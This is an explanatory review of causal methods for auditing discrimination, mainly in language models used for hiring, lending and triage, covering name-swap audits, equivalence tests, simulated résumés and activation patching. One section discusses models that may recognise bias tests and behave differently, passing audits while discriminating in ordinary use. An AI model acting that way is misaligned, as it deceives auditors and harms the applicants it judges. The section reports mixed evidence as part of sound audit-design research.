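The additional cases for race come from the pathways through grades and test scores. Ordinary matching compares people with similar grades and scores, which blocks those pathways. For sex, the two methods flag almost the same number of cases.

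The rule doesn't use race or sex, so applicants with identical grades and test scores always get the same decision. If matching were perfect, ordinary situation testing would find no cases. It finds 33 and 77 because the neighbours are only similar, and a small difference can change the decision near the cut-off.

A simulated bank in the same paper shows how this happens. The bank ignores sex and approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. Ordinary situation testing still flagged 55 women. In these cases, the matched women averaged $224,837 on this measure and the matched men $227,919, just below and just above the cut-off.

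Counterfactual situation testing can make the same kind of error. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included each woman and her counterfactual among the neighbours, it flagged 420 women at the simulated bank, but the bank would have approved only 376 of them if they had been men. They count the other 44 as possible discrimination in borderline cases. Since the bank's rule is known, running it on a woman's counterfactual file shows directly whether the bank would have approved her as a man. Neighbours are more useful when nobody can repeat the decision, as with a human committee.

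The method also found 130 cases among non-white women when it treated race and sex as one combined attribute, but only 8 when it required separate findings for both race and sex. Alvarez and Ruggieri see this as support for recognising intersectional discrimination in law, but the support is weak because in most of the additional cases the separate tests showed a large difference for race and almost none for sex.

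Every counterfactual file depends on the assumed equations, which are the weakest part of the method. Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the truth of the equations as secondary, as long as the people involved agree on them. Agreement may settle a dispute, but if the equations overstate the effect of race on test scores, the method will compare non-white applicants with white applicants who are too strong. The significance test doesn't account for this error.

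### People missing from the records

Berkeley's records cover only people who applied, the census pay data cover only people with jobs, and the COMPAS data cover only people the police arrested. This selection can create an apparent effect or hide a real one.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a firm. Half of each group are strong candidates, but the firm doesn't record which. A recruiter interviews all the men but only the strong women. A manager then hires 80% of the strong men, 40% of the other men and 60% of the strong women.

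| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Interviewed | 500 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 300 | 600 |
| Hired, as a share of those interviewed | 60% | 60% |
| Hired, as a share of those who applied | 30% | 60% |

The recruiter turned away half the women, and the manager was 20 percentage points less likely to hire a strong woman than a strong man. But if the firm keeps records only of interviews, sex appears to make no difference. If the manager had treated strong women and strong men alike, the firm would have hired 80% of the women it interviewed and 60% of the men, and the manager would have seemed to favour women.

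The distortion arises because getting an interview is a collider, a variable that both sex and ability affect. Sex and ability are unrelated among all applicants, but the women who get interviews are stronger on average than the men who do. Recording more interviews would not remove the distortion. If the firm recorded ability, the analyst could compare strong women with strong men and find the manager's bias, but not the recruiter's, because the women the recruiter turned away would still be missing from the records.

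Police records can mislead in the same way. If officers stop members of one group on weaker suspicion, the people they stop from that group will have done less, on average, to justify an arrest. Equal arrest rates among those stopped could then hide unequal treatment.

The oximeter study may have a similar problem. It includes only patients who stayed in intensive care for at least 24 hours and had an arterial blood test within five minutes after an oximeter reading. Doctors are more likely to order that test if they are worried about a patient's oxygen level. A falsely reassuring reading could keep a patient out of the data, so the study may miss some of the patients the error harmed most.

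An analyst can reduce the problem by getting records from an earlier stage, such as all applications instead of only interviews. In the example, a count of the women and men who applied would have been enough to show the gap. Without such records, the analyst can calculate bounds like those for hidden common causes, or limit the conclusion to how the manager treated the people interviewed. Even the narrower conclusion requires a record of the interviewees' ability.

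## Experiments that change the name on an application

When a program makes the decision, a tester can submit her own applications instead of relying on old records. In a name-substitution audit, she submits the same application under names that signal different groups. Because she chooses the names, no confounder can link them to the rest of the application, and any systematic difference in the decisions is an effect of the names.

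### What a name swap isolates

In the first hiring example, a name swap would detect only 3 of the 12 points by which women trail men. The swap leaves the rest of the application unchanged, so it blocks the pathways through education and experience.

The effect of a name can also depend on the rest of the application. In the small scoring model with the added term 2QN, raising N by 1 changes the score by 2Q − 3, which is −1 for an applicant with a qualification of 1 and +1 for one with a qualification of 2. An audit would therefore find a penalty on women's names if it used weak applications and a bonus if it used strong ones.

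Names convey education, income and citizenship as well as sex and race, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. If the Black names on a tester's list suggest poorer families than the White names do, a model that responds only to class will appear to respond to race. Someone who claims that the model responds to race therefore has to show that its decisions still differ between Black and White names that suggest the same class. An employer who forbids any influence of the name doesn't need to separate the two. Using many names for each group keeps one unusual name from deciding the result, but it doesn't remove a difference in class between the lists.

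### Human employers and fourteen language models

Economists used this method on human employers first. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

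In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the second experiment to language models. They matched fictitious candidates to about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs that differed only in the name, with one Black name and one White name in each pair. Thirteen of them also judged 48,048 pairs with one man's name and one woman's name. The table shows results for seven of the models. Positive gaps favour White names or men, and gaps of 0.35 points or less are not statistically significant.

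| Model | Race gap, in points | Pairs where only the White name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
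| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured White names and men. It accepted 91% of candidates, but its acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points lower for Black names than for White ones, so it rejected Black names about a quarter more often. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four had no significant gap, although the gaps for two of the nine are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. Ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women.

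### Separating the name from the wording around it

Keita and colleagues asked models for a salary estimate instead of an interview decision. They wrote a woman's and a man's version of each of 2,484 public résumés, with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

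To find out how much of this came from the names, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and four of the models and combined each set of names with each set of descriptions. With the descriptions held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models and had no detectable effect in GPT-4o-mini. In the role of senior expert, only Llama showed a detectable effect, an increase of 2.0%. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate by about 1% to 3% in all eight combinations of model and role.

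Changing only the names would have missed the part of the effect that came from the descriptions. But that part is harder to interpret, because some of the phrases used for men, such as "senior manager", could suggest both that the applicant was a man and that the applicant had more responsibility.

### Changed decisions behind a small gap

The average gap for GPT-oss-120b was close to zero, yet the name changed the decision in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, or 11.7%. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a clear gap, it was 5.8%. The significance test that Gao and colleagues use, McNemar's test, asks only whether the changes balance. If b pairs favour the White name and c pairs favour the Black name, the test computes

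(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and counts a result above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. The result is about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.5 for GPT-oss-120b. The second model passes because its changes nearly cancel, although it made more of them.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, but a model can still answer the same request differently on another run. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a model changes its answer when nothing in the request changes. It cites a clinical system that changed its answer in 8.7% of repeated pairs at its default settings. Without such a baseline for GPT-oss-120b, it is unclear how much of the 11.7% comes from names.

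Models may change more decisions in response to a protected attribute when they write out their reasoning before answering. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave three models short descriptions of people and asked them to predict income, reoffending or credit default. They made pairs of descriptions by changing the stated sex or race instead of a name. The models gave different answers within 1.7% of the 41,404 pairs without reasoning and 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 of the original differences and created 3,508 new ones. Yet it had no consistent effect on the average gap between groups, which grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and hardly changed in one.

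On the reoffending data, reasoning created 344 differences between predictions for the White and non-White versions in Qwen3-32B, and 351 in QwQ-32B. Qwen3-32B predicted reoffending only for the White version in 170 of these cases and only for the non-White version in 174. For QwQ-32B, the split was 82 to 269. A comparison of averages would reveal the new differences in QwQ-32B but miss almost all of those in Qwen3-32B, where the two directions nearly cancel out.

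Pan and colleagues rule out random sampling as the cause, because their models also chose the most likely next word every time. The new differences could still arise because a long chain of reasoning gives any small change of wording more chances to alter the answer. Testing an irrelevant change, such as a different hobby, would show how many of them are specific to sex or race.

### When a null result comes close to a pass

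An audit that finds no significant effect may still have missed a large one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to find out how large an effect their audit could have missed. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In hiring, lending and medical triage, the models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applications at a time. The study planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's. None was significant after a correction for multiple tests, which is necessary because 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false positives even if names had no effect.

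An audit has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error for the original hiring rankings was 0.090 positions, so the smallest effect the audit could reliably detect was about 0.25 positions. It would usually have missed an effect a quarter of that size.

An equivalence test requires evidence that the effect is small. The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference in either direction that will count as negligible. The model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies within that margin. If the audit is too small or noisy, the interval will be too wide to fit and the model will fail, whereas in an ordinary significance test the same noise makes a "no difference" result more likely.

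Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions, from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), an audit of how models distribute charitable aid. The original hiring rankings failed the test because they could exclude only differences above 0.174 positions. After seeing this first estimate, the researchers decided to collect another 12,000 placements, which reduced the bound to 0.052, and the rankings passed. They had fixed the margin before the extension. The lending and triage rankings remained too imprecise to exclude a difference as large as the margin.

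A model can pass an equivalence test and still treat groups differently. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names. The 95% interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, excludes zero, although the difference was not significant after the correction. The model passed the equivalence test because the test bounded the difference at 0.084 points, just inside the margin.

The margin came from an earlier finding, not from a judgment about how large a difference is harmless. Ratings are whole numbers, so an average difference of 0.084 could mean that 8.4% of applications gain a full point. If that point took all of them past the employer's cut-off, interview rates would differ by 8.4 percentage points. The yes-or-no decisions in the same audit are reassuring, since their gap was −0.2 percentage points (interval −0.5 to +0.2). But an employer that uses ratings would need to choose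 a margin based on its own cut-off.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to check whether their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, and both intervals excluded zero. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The check shows that the analysis can detect the larger disparities once they are in the rankings, but not that the models registered the names.

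Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain, and none of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was significant after correction. The evidence against a difference was stronger for pain ratings than for decisions about opioids. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, but their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. They do not treat the opioid results as proof that there was no difference.

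Commercial audits may not make this distinction. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describes a tool that labels each result PASS, INVESTIGATE or FAIL, and demonstrates it on 100 base candidates. Even if changing the name altered no decisions in a sample that small, it could still alter decisions for up to 3% of applicants overall.

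A narrow confidence interval around zero shows only that the average gap is small. The 95% interval for GPT-oss-120b's race gap runs from −0.61 to +0.27 points, so the model would pass an equivalence test with a margin of one point, even though some of its decisions changed with the name. To support a claim about individuals, a tester could set a margin for the share of decisions that change with the name, minus the share that change when the model processes the same file twice.

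### Order, ties and mismatched files

When a model compares several applications, their order can matter as much as the names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the application listed first gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of any group, although the data can't show that the order effect was larger. By contrast, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that four other models favoured résumés that came later. Two of these models picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first.

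Testers can control for an applicant's position in a list by giving each group every position equally often. But this also removes a pathway that may operate in practice. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically and surnames differ between ethnic groups, ethnicity can affect the decision through an applicant's position, and an audit with balanced positions would not detect that effect.

Forbidding ties can create an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, compared résumés that differed in a passage about community activities and interests. When the models had to choose a winner, the selection rate for minority backgrounds appeared to be 0.39 times the rate for Anglo ones. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared.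 They conclude that the disparity under forced choice reflects the format, not discrimination. That seems right for an employer who accepts ties, but an employer who makes the model choose will still get the forced choices, whatever causes them.

An experiment can also reintroduce confounding by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested a different wording of their instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points because the schedule for assigning names had put more of them on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect fell to −0.01.

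### Models that recognise the test

A model that receives four applications, identical except for names from four racial groups, may detect that it is being tested for bias. If it behaves differently when it detects a test, it could pass the audit and still discriminate in ordinary use.

Lukk compared transparent and disguised versions of a test in which fourteen models divided $10,000 among people asking for help. When the requests differed only in the names, the median model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, the median model split it equally in only 2% of the comparisons by race, and the average gap between White and other names rose from $36 to $121. Part of this increase may be chance. Different situations add random variation, which raises the average because Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction.

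Equal splits don't prove that the models recognised a test. Lukk notes that the models may have learned to respond this way to prompts that resemble bias tests, or that equal treatment may be the right answer to identical requests. Vohra and Ravikiran's results fit the idea that equal treatment is the right answer. Their models tied all sets of otherwise identical applications, including those that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But when asked about the purpose of these requests, the models described 89% of both kinds as tests of fairness or bias. Since the content was identical whenever the models recognised a test, the experiment can't show whether the ties came from the identical content or from recognising the test.

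Measuring whether a model recognizes a test is also difficult. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they classified 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but also 74% of similar requests that contained no comparison between groups. When they described the purpose in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised tests fairness tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that detects recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

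The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In an experiment reported in *Value Leakage* (2026), a note saying that the prompt was a test greatly reduced bias in most models. That bias came from the models' own values, not from anyone's race or sex, so the result may not apply to hiring. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which models' behaviour changed little when they mentioned being tested. An auditor can make recognition less likely by showing the model one application at a time, in the employer's usual format. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models answered in their own words, none described such single applications as tests of fairness.

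### Why audits disagree about direction

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Gao and colleagues ran the same experiment on every model they tested and found opposite race gaps in GPT-3.5-turbo and nine later models. Age may not explain the reversal, because they tested only one model from 2023, and Lukk's review of earlier audits includes another from that year, Claude 2.0, that favoured women and minorities. The models also differ in more than age. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no significant gap.

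The evidence that the format of the question reverses the direction of the effect is weaker. Lukk's models gave Black, Hispanic and Asian names slightly higher ratings than White names, but ranked Asian names slightly lower. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage. When they reran Lukk's requests for aid, the estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that the reversal may depend partly on forcing models to rank applications without ties.

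The type of output probably matters more. DeepSeek models favoured women when making interview decisions in Gao and colleagues' study but gave men higher salaries in Keita and colleagues' experiment, even with the descriptions held fixed. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model, which may also explain some of the difference. The apparent conflict for GPT-4o-mini has a simpler cause. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in interview decisions and gave the men's versions higher salaries, but the separate experiment found that the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect on salary.

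The realism of a prompt can affect the size of a gap and whether one appears. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic context to hiring prompts brought back bias, in favour of Black and female candidates. Most of Gao and colleagues' later models also favoured these groups, so realism doesn't explain why other audits find bias against them.

Different cues for the same group can also lead to different conclusions about who is favoured, as they did in a study of 14.8 million prompts cited by Young and Matthews. Some cues may be too faint for a model to recognise the group. In Chen and Xiao's study, models identified an applicant's background every time from explicit cues, but only 9% to 69% of the time from faint ones, depending on the model. If a model doesn't connect a name with a group, finding that the name has no effect is little evidence of how the model would treat an applicant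 whose group it could recognise.

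## Simulated applicants and path-by-path scores

A name swap can't measure how sex or race affects a score through education or experience. Public collections of real résumés rarely help because they usually omit the applicants' sex and race. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) therefore simulates a population of applicants, has language models score them, and divides the effect of sex or race on the scores among several pathways.

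### Building the applicants

The dataset contains 60,884 résumés for five occupations: nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Yu and colleagues built each one in four steps:

1. They took a working person aged 18 to 44 from a 2023 Census Bureau survey, which gave the person's sex, race, age, state and education.
2. They predicted years of experience from a second survey, which follows households over time, and added random variation.
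3. They drew a first name from national records for people of that sex and age, and a surname from census figures for that race.
4. Fixed rules turned this profile into a résumé, with invented schools and employers.

Sex and race are therefore related to education and experience roughly as they are in the surveys. But the simulation leaves out some pathways that exist in real life. First names depend only on sex and age, so race can't affect a score through a distinctively Black first name, the signal that Bertrand and Mullainathan used. The analysis records an address only as a state, so it can't show the effect of a neighbourhood.

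A simulation can also accidentally omit a pathway that exists in the real data. In *FAIRCAUSESYN*, Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025) used a language model to generate records resembling those of 299 heart-failure patients. The direct effect of sex on the outcome was similar in the real and generated records (−4.8 and −4.3 percentage points), but the indirect effect shrank from −4.7 points to almost zero. PopResume draws its profiles from survey statistics, which makes this omission less likely.

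### Splitting the score

Each model read a job description and a résumé and gave a score from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as qualifications, which an employer might defend as a business necessity, and names and state as proxies. To split the effect of being a man rather than a woman, they estimate five average scores:

- F, if everyone were a woman;
- M, if everyone were a man;
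- a, if everyone were a man but had the qualifications and proxies of a woman;
- b, if everyone were a man with a woman's qualifications and a man's proxies;
- c, if everyone were a man with a man's qualifications and a woman's proxies.

The three parts of the effect are then

direct = a − F

qualifications = ½[(M − b) + (c − a)]

proxies = ½[(M − c) + (b − a)]

The last two parts are averages over the two orders in which the mediators can change. The three parts add up to the total effect, M − F.

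The averages a, b and c describe applicants who don't exist, so the analyst has to estimate them. For c, the estimator predicts men's scores from their qualifications, proxies and background. It averages these predictions first over men's qualifications and then over women's proxies. Like the estimator in the oximeter study, it corrects each step with weighted prediction errors. Men with names typical of women get the largest weights, because they are the best evidence of how the model scores men with such names. If 99 of every 100 applicants with a certain type of name are women, each man with that type of name counts 99 times as much as a man whose type of name is equally common in both sexes.

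For accountants, the four models that read résumés as text gave these results, in points, for men relative to women:

| Model | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.34 | +3.37 | −3.05 | +2.02 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.39 | +0.97 | +1.52 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.18 | +2.22 | −2.63 | +1.59 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | +1.08 | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 |

All the figures are significantly different from zero except Mistral's direct, proxy and qualification parts. In the first row, the parts sum to the total of 2.34 (3.37 − 3.05 + 2.02). Taken literally, Llama adds 3.37 points because an applicant is a man, subtracts 3.05 because of his name and state, and adds 2.02 for his qualifications. This is strange because the résumé doesn't state the applicant's sex, and the first name is by far the clearest sign of it.

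### Patterns across 120 cases

Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis for five occupations, two protected attributes and three formats, with four models for each combination. The formats were text, a picture of the résumé, and a picture that included a generated photo of the applicant. They report five patterns, and a case can fit more than one:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé doesn't state the attribute or show a photo | 49 of 80 |
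| Direct and indirect effects cancel, leaving no significant total | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

Mistral's scores for construction labourers are an example of direct and indirect effects cancelling out. Being a man had a direct effect of −2.43 points and an indirect effect of +2.67, and the total effect of +0.24 was not significant.

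An effect counts as present in these figures if its 95% interval excludes zero, and as absent otherwise. Yu and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests. If there were no real direct effects, about 4 of the 80 tests would still appear significant, so chance alone can't explain 49 if the intervals are accurate. The three patterns with only 6 cases are less certain, and each also requires at least one effect to be absent. For example, Llama's scores for teachers are classified as showing an effect of sex through qualifications only. That effect is estimated at 0.83 points, but the interval for the effect through proxies runs from −0.58 to +0.67, so a proxy effect almost as large is possible.

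Many of the significant effects are also small. Of the 49 direct effects, 32 are below one point on the 100-point scale, and the smallest is 0.03 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Where the direct effects may come from

Yu and colleagues conclude from the 49 cases that models infer the protected attribute from details such as names or education, then use it directly in the score. Models may well do this, but the influence would then pass through the name or the education and should count as part of that mediator's effect.

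The dataset's design suggests that the true direct effect is zero in all 80 cases without photos. The rules for generating a résumé use the applicant's name, state, education, experience and age, but not sex or race. If a woman and a man had the same values for those five attributes, their résumés would differ only in random details such as the name of a school, so no model could treat them differently because of their sex. Yu and colleagues do not test this inference.

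The estimated direct effects could instead come from the way the analysis simplifies the mediators. It classifies first names as typical of women, typical of men, or neutral. A name is typical of one sex if more than 75% of the people who have it are of that sex. The models receive the exact name, so they can respond to differences between names in the same class.

Suppose 1,000 applicants are called Emma, of whom 999 are women, and 100 are called Casey, of whom 80 are women. Both names are classed as typical of women. A model gives every Casey 3 points more than every Emma and doesn't otherwise respond to sex. Nearly all the men in this class are called Casey, so the men gain 2.9 points on average, while the women gain 0.2. The analysis compares men and women within the same class of name, so it counts the 2.6-point gap between them as a direct effect of sex, even though the gap comes entirely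 from the names.

The other mediators lose detail too. The analysis reduces seven levels of education to three, so an associate's degree and a bachelor's degree count as the same. It sorts surnames into Asian, Black, White and neutral, with a threshold of 50%, and states into four regions. Leaving a mediator out of the graph moves its whole effect into the direct part, and recording a mediator coarsely can move some of its effect there.

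The second possible source is the small number of people with names typical of the other sex. Both a and c describe men with women's names, so both depend heavily on the few such men. If these men score unusually high, or if they tend to have names like Casey while most women have names like Emma, the estimates of a and c will both be too high. If both are 3 points too high, the direct part will be 3 points too high and the proxy part 3 points too low. The total and the qualification part don't change.

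Llama's results for accountants fit this pattern. If the true direct effect is zero and an error of this kind explains the whole 3.37 points, the effect through proxies is +0.32 instead of −3.05. The same correction gives −0.41 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.96 for Gemini. The data don't show that the error is this large, and some of the direct part may come from education. But the three models may not favour men directly or penalise their names strongly, as they seemed to.

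The other results point the same way, though less clearly. Of the 49 direct effects, 26 are effects of sex, and in 19 of these the direct and proxy parts have opposite signs. Some models could really respond to names and states in ways that produce this pattern, but a shared error would produce it in any model. The confidence intervals don't rule out this error, because resampling the same applicants doesn't restore detail that the classes removed.

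### What happens when a photo is added

The résumés with photos provide a partial check on the estimator, because a photo opens a direct pathway from sex to the score, outside all the listed mediators. When InternVL2-8B, a model that reads images, scored construction labourers without photos, men's total advantage was 0.07 points and the direct part was 0.14. With photos, the total rose to 7.16 and the direct part to 7.36. The photo was the only new sign of sex, so it probably caused the increase, and the estimator correctly assigned nearly all of it to the direct pathway.

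Gemini's results for the same occupation are harder to explain. Adding photos barely changed the total, from 0.56 to 0.45 points, but the direct part fell from 2.96 to 0.44 and the proxy part rose from −2.66 to −0.20. A photo gives the model more information about sex, so we wouldn't expect it to shrink the direct effect. Names may have affected Gemini's scores less when there was a photo, or the estimate without photos may have been wrong.

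These results suggest that the method can detect a large direct effect, but smaller ones may be artefacts. Yu and colleagues found that the direct effect became noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons with and without photos.

### Planting a known effect

A better check would be to build a scoring model with a known effect along one pathway and see whether the estimator recovers it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't done this and leave it to future work. Other researchers have tested related estimators on simulated data with known answers.

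In *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*, Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues (2025) generated 21,600 datasets with known direct and indirect effects and used them to test five types of estimator, from simple linear regression to methods similar to the one in PopResume. Nearly all recovered the total effect, but their estimates of the direct and indirect effects often had errors in opposite directions, especially when an estimator assumed a linear model and the true model was not linear. The more advanced methods did well in most settings. The study estimated one effect for all mediators together, so it doesn't show how well the estimators can separate qualifications from proxies.

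Zhang and colleagues tested the estimator that Yu and colleagues adapted, and their test involved a single pathway among several. They simulated two systems with true effects of −0.125 and −0.163 and drew samples of 32,000 records. The average error was 0.5% of the true effect in the first system and 4% in the second. A method that combined the two groups of mediators into one had errors of 26% and 192%.

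They also simulated patients from real intensive-care records. The true effect along the pathway was almost zero in these simulations, so they test for false alarms rather than the ability to find an effect. With rescaled weights, the average error was at most 0.4 percentage points. Without rescaling, it reached 2.5 points in the simulation based on the Boston hospital, with a standard error of 17.6 points. Yu and colleagues' formula doesn't include the rescaling.

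Zhang and colleagues found that their estimator performed fairly well when one group was much smaller than the other. This result is only partly reassuring for PopResume, where the problem is that women and men rarely share the same type of name. The planted effects also passed through fully recorded mediators, so the tests don't show what happens when an analyst replaces exact names with three classes.

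### Planted effects in written CVs

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) comes closer to a test on résumés. In its structural causal model, gender affects an applicant's quality only through mediators such as education and work experience. GPT-4o wrote a personal statement for each simulated applicant. To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed the applicant's gender, recomputed the other characteristics with the same noise terms, and had GPT-4o rewrite the statement from the same template. The difference between a model's outputs for the two statements is the effect of gender on that model for that applicant.

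They then tested whether several methods could estimate such effects without seeing the counterfactual statements. The best method searched for a similar applicant with the other value of the characteristic, using a model trained on the same task to judge similarity. On the CV data, its error score was 0.35, where 0 is perfect, and it ordered pairs of effects correctly 72% of the time. Asking a language model to rewrite the statement as if the characteristic had been different gave an error score of 0.52 and ordered pairs correctly 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. An auditor who asks a language model to rewrite an applicant's CV as if the applicant had been a man may therefore get a poor estimate of the effect, even if the CV is convincing.

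These are total effects, so the results don't show whether any method can separate pathways, and they leave some of the models' behaviour unexplained. Changing gender moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.37 for the true quality label in the simulation. Toker and colleagues think that training to reduce bias made GPT-4o less sensitive to gender. But gender affects the true label only through mediators such as education and experience, so GPT-4o may instead give those mediators less weight than the simulation does.

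The same simulator could separate the pathways. A researcher could change an applicant's gender, keep the original education and experience, and have GPT-4o write the statement again. The change in a model's score would be the direct effect for that applicant, plus any effect of incidental changes in the wording.

PopResume would allow an even simpler test, because its résumés come from fixed rules. A researcher could replace the language model with a formula that subtracts 3 points for any name in the class typical of women, then check whether the estimator returns a proxy effect of the right size and no direct effect. A second formula could give each name its own penalty, based on the share of people with that name who are women. If the estimator passed the first test but returned a direct effect in the second, the error would come from grouping names into classes.

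An auditor could test the pathway through first names without the estimator. She could replace each woman's first name with one drawn from the records for men of the same age, change the email address to match, and have the model score the résumé again. That would measure the effect of the exact names without relying on the few men who have names typical of women.

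## Evidence from inside the model

Name swaps and simulated applicants show how a model's output responds to its input, but not which steps of the computation produce the response. A tester with a copy of the model can also read and change its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. She can then test, for example, whether a first name affects a hiring decision through some part of the network that represents race.

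### Copying an activation from one run to another

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information between words, and neurons, which process the information at each word. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated these components as mediators and applied Pearl's definitions to them. Measuring the indirect effect of gender through one component takes three runs of the model:

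1. Run the original sentence and record the output.
2. Run a version with a different gender and save the component's activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the component's activations with the saved ones and let the later parts of the network respond.

The indirect effect is the change in output between the first run and the third. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the changed sentence and keeps the component at its original value.

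In one example, the sentence is "The nurse said that", and the output is the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". These probabilities are 3.1% and 22.4%, so the ratio is 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" makes them 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio 13.1. Vig and colleagues express effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

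A large effect of this kind can occur without bias, because "he" is the natural pronoun for a man. Even if the model gave "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse", the total effect would be about 12. The method finds components that transmit gender, but someone still has to judge whether their influence on a particular output is wrongful.

A tester can run both versions of a file through a network, so the identification problems of recorded data do not arise. She can compute mixed quantities such as S(1, Q(0)) directly, without a cross-world assumption. She can also handle a recanting witness by sending a component's old value along one route and its new value along another.

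In a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Vig and colleagues found that changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. An untrained network showed no such concentration.

However, testing components one at a time can understate or overstate their combined effect. Suppose a model deducts 3 points if either of two activations indicates that the file is a woman's. If the tester starts with a woman's file and copies in one activation from a man's, the other activation still triggers the deduction, so the score doesn't change. Each activation appears to have no effect, but copying both raises the score by 3 points. If the tester starts with the man's file instead, copying in either activation from the woman's lowers the score by 3 points, so the separate effects add up to 6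 points, twice the true penalty.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found such interactions in GPT-2. Changing two attention heads together could have a clearly different effect from the sum of changing each alone. Vig and colleagues had found that the effect of changing all heads together differed from the sum of their individual effects by at most 11.3%, so a small overall discrepancy can hide larger ones between particular pairs. Testing every combination isn't feasible because there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose 10 heads out of 144. Yan and colleagues use a faster search that finds influential sets, but it can't rule out that other sets also matter.

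### Information that a model contains but may not use

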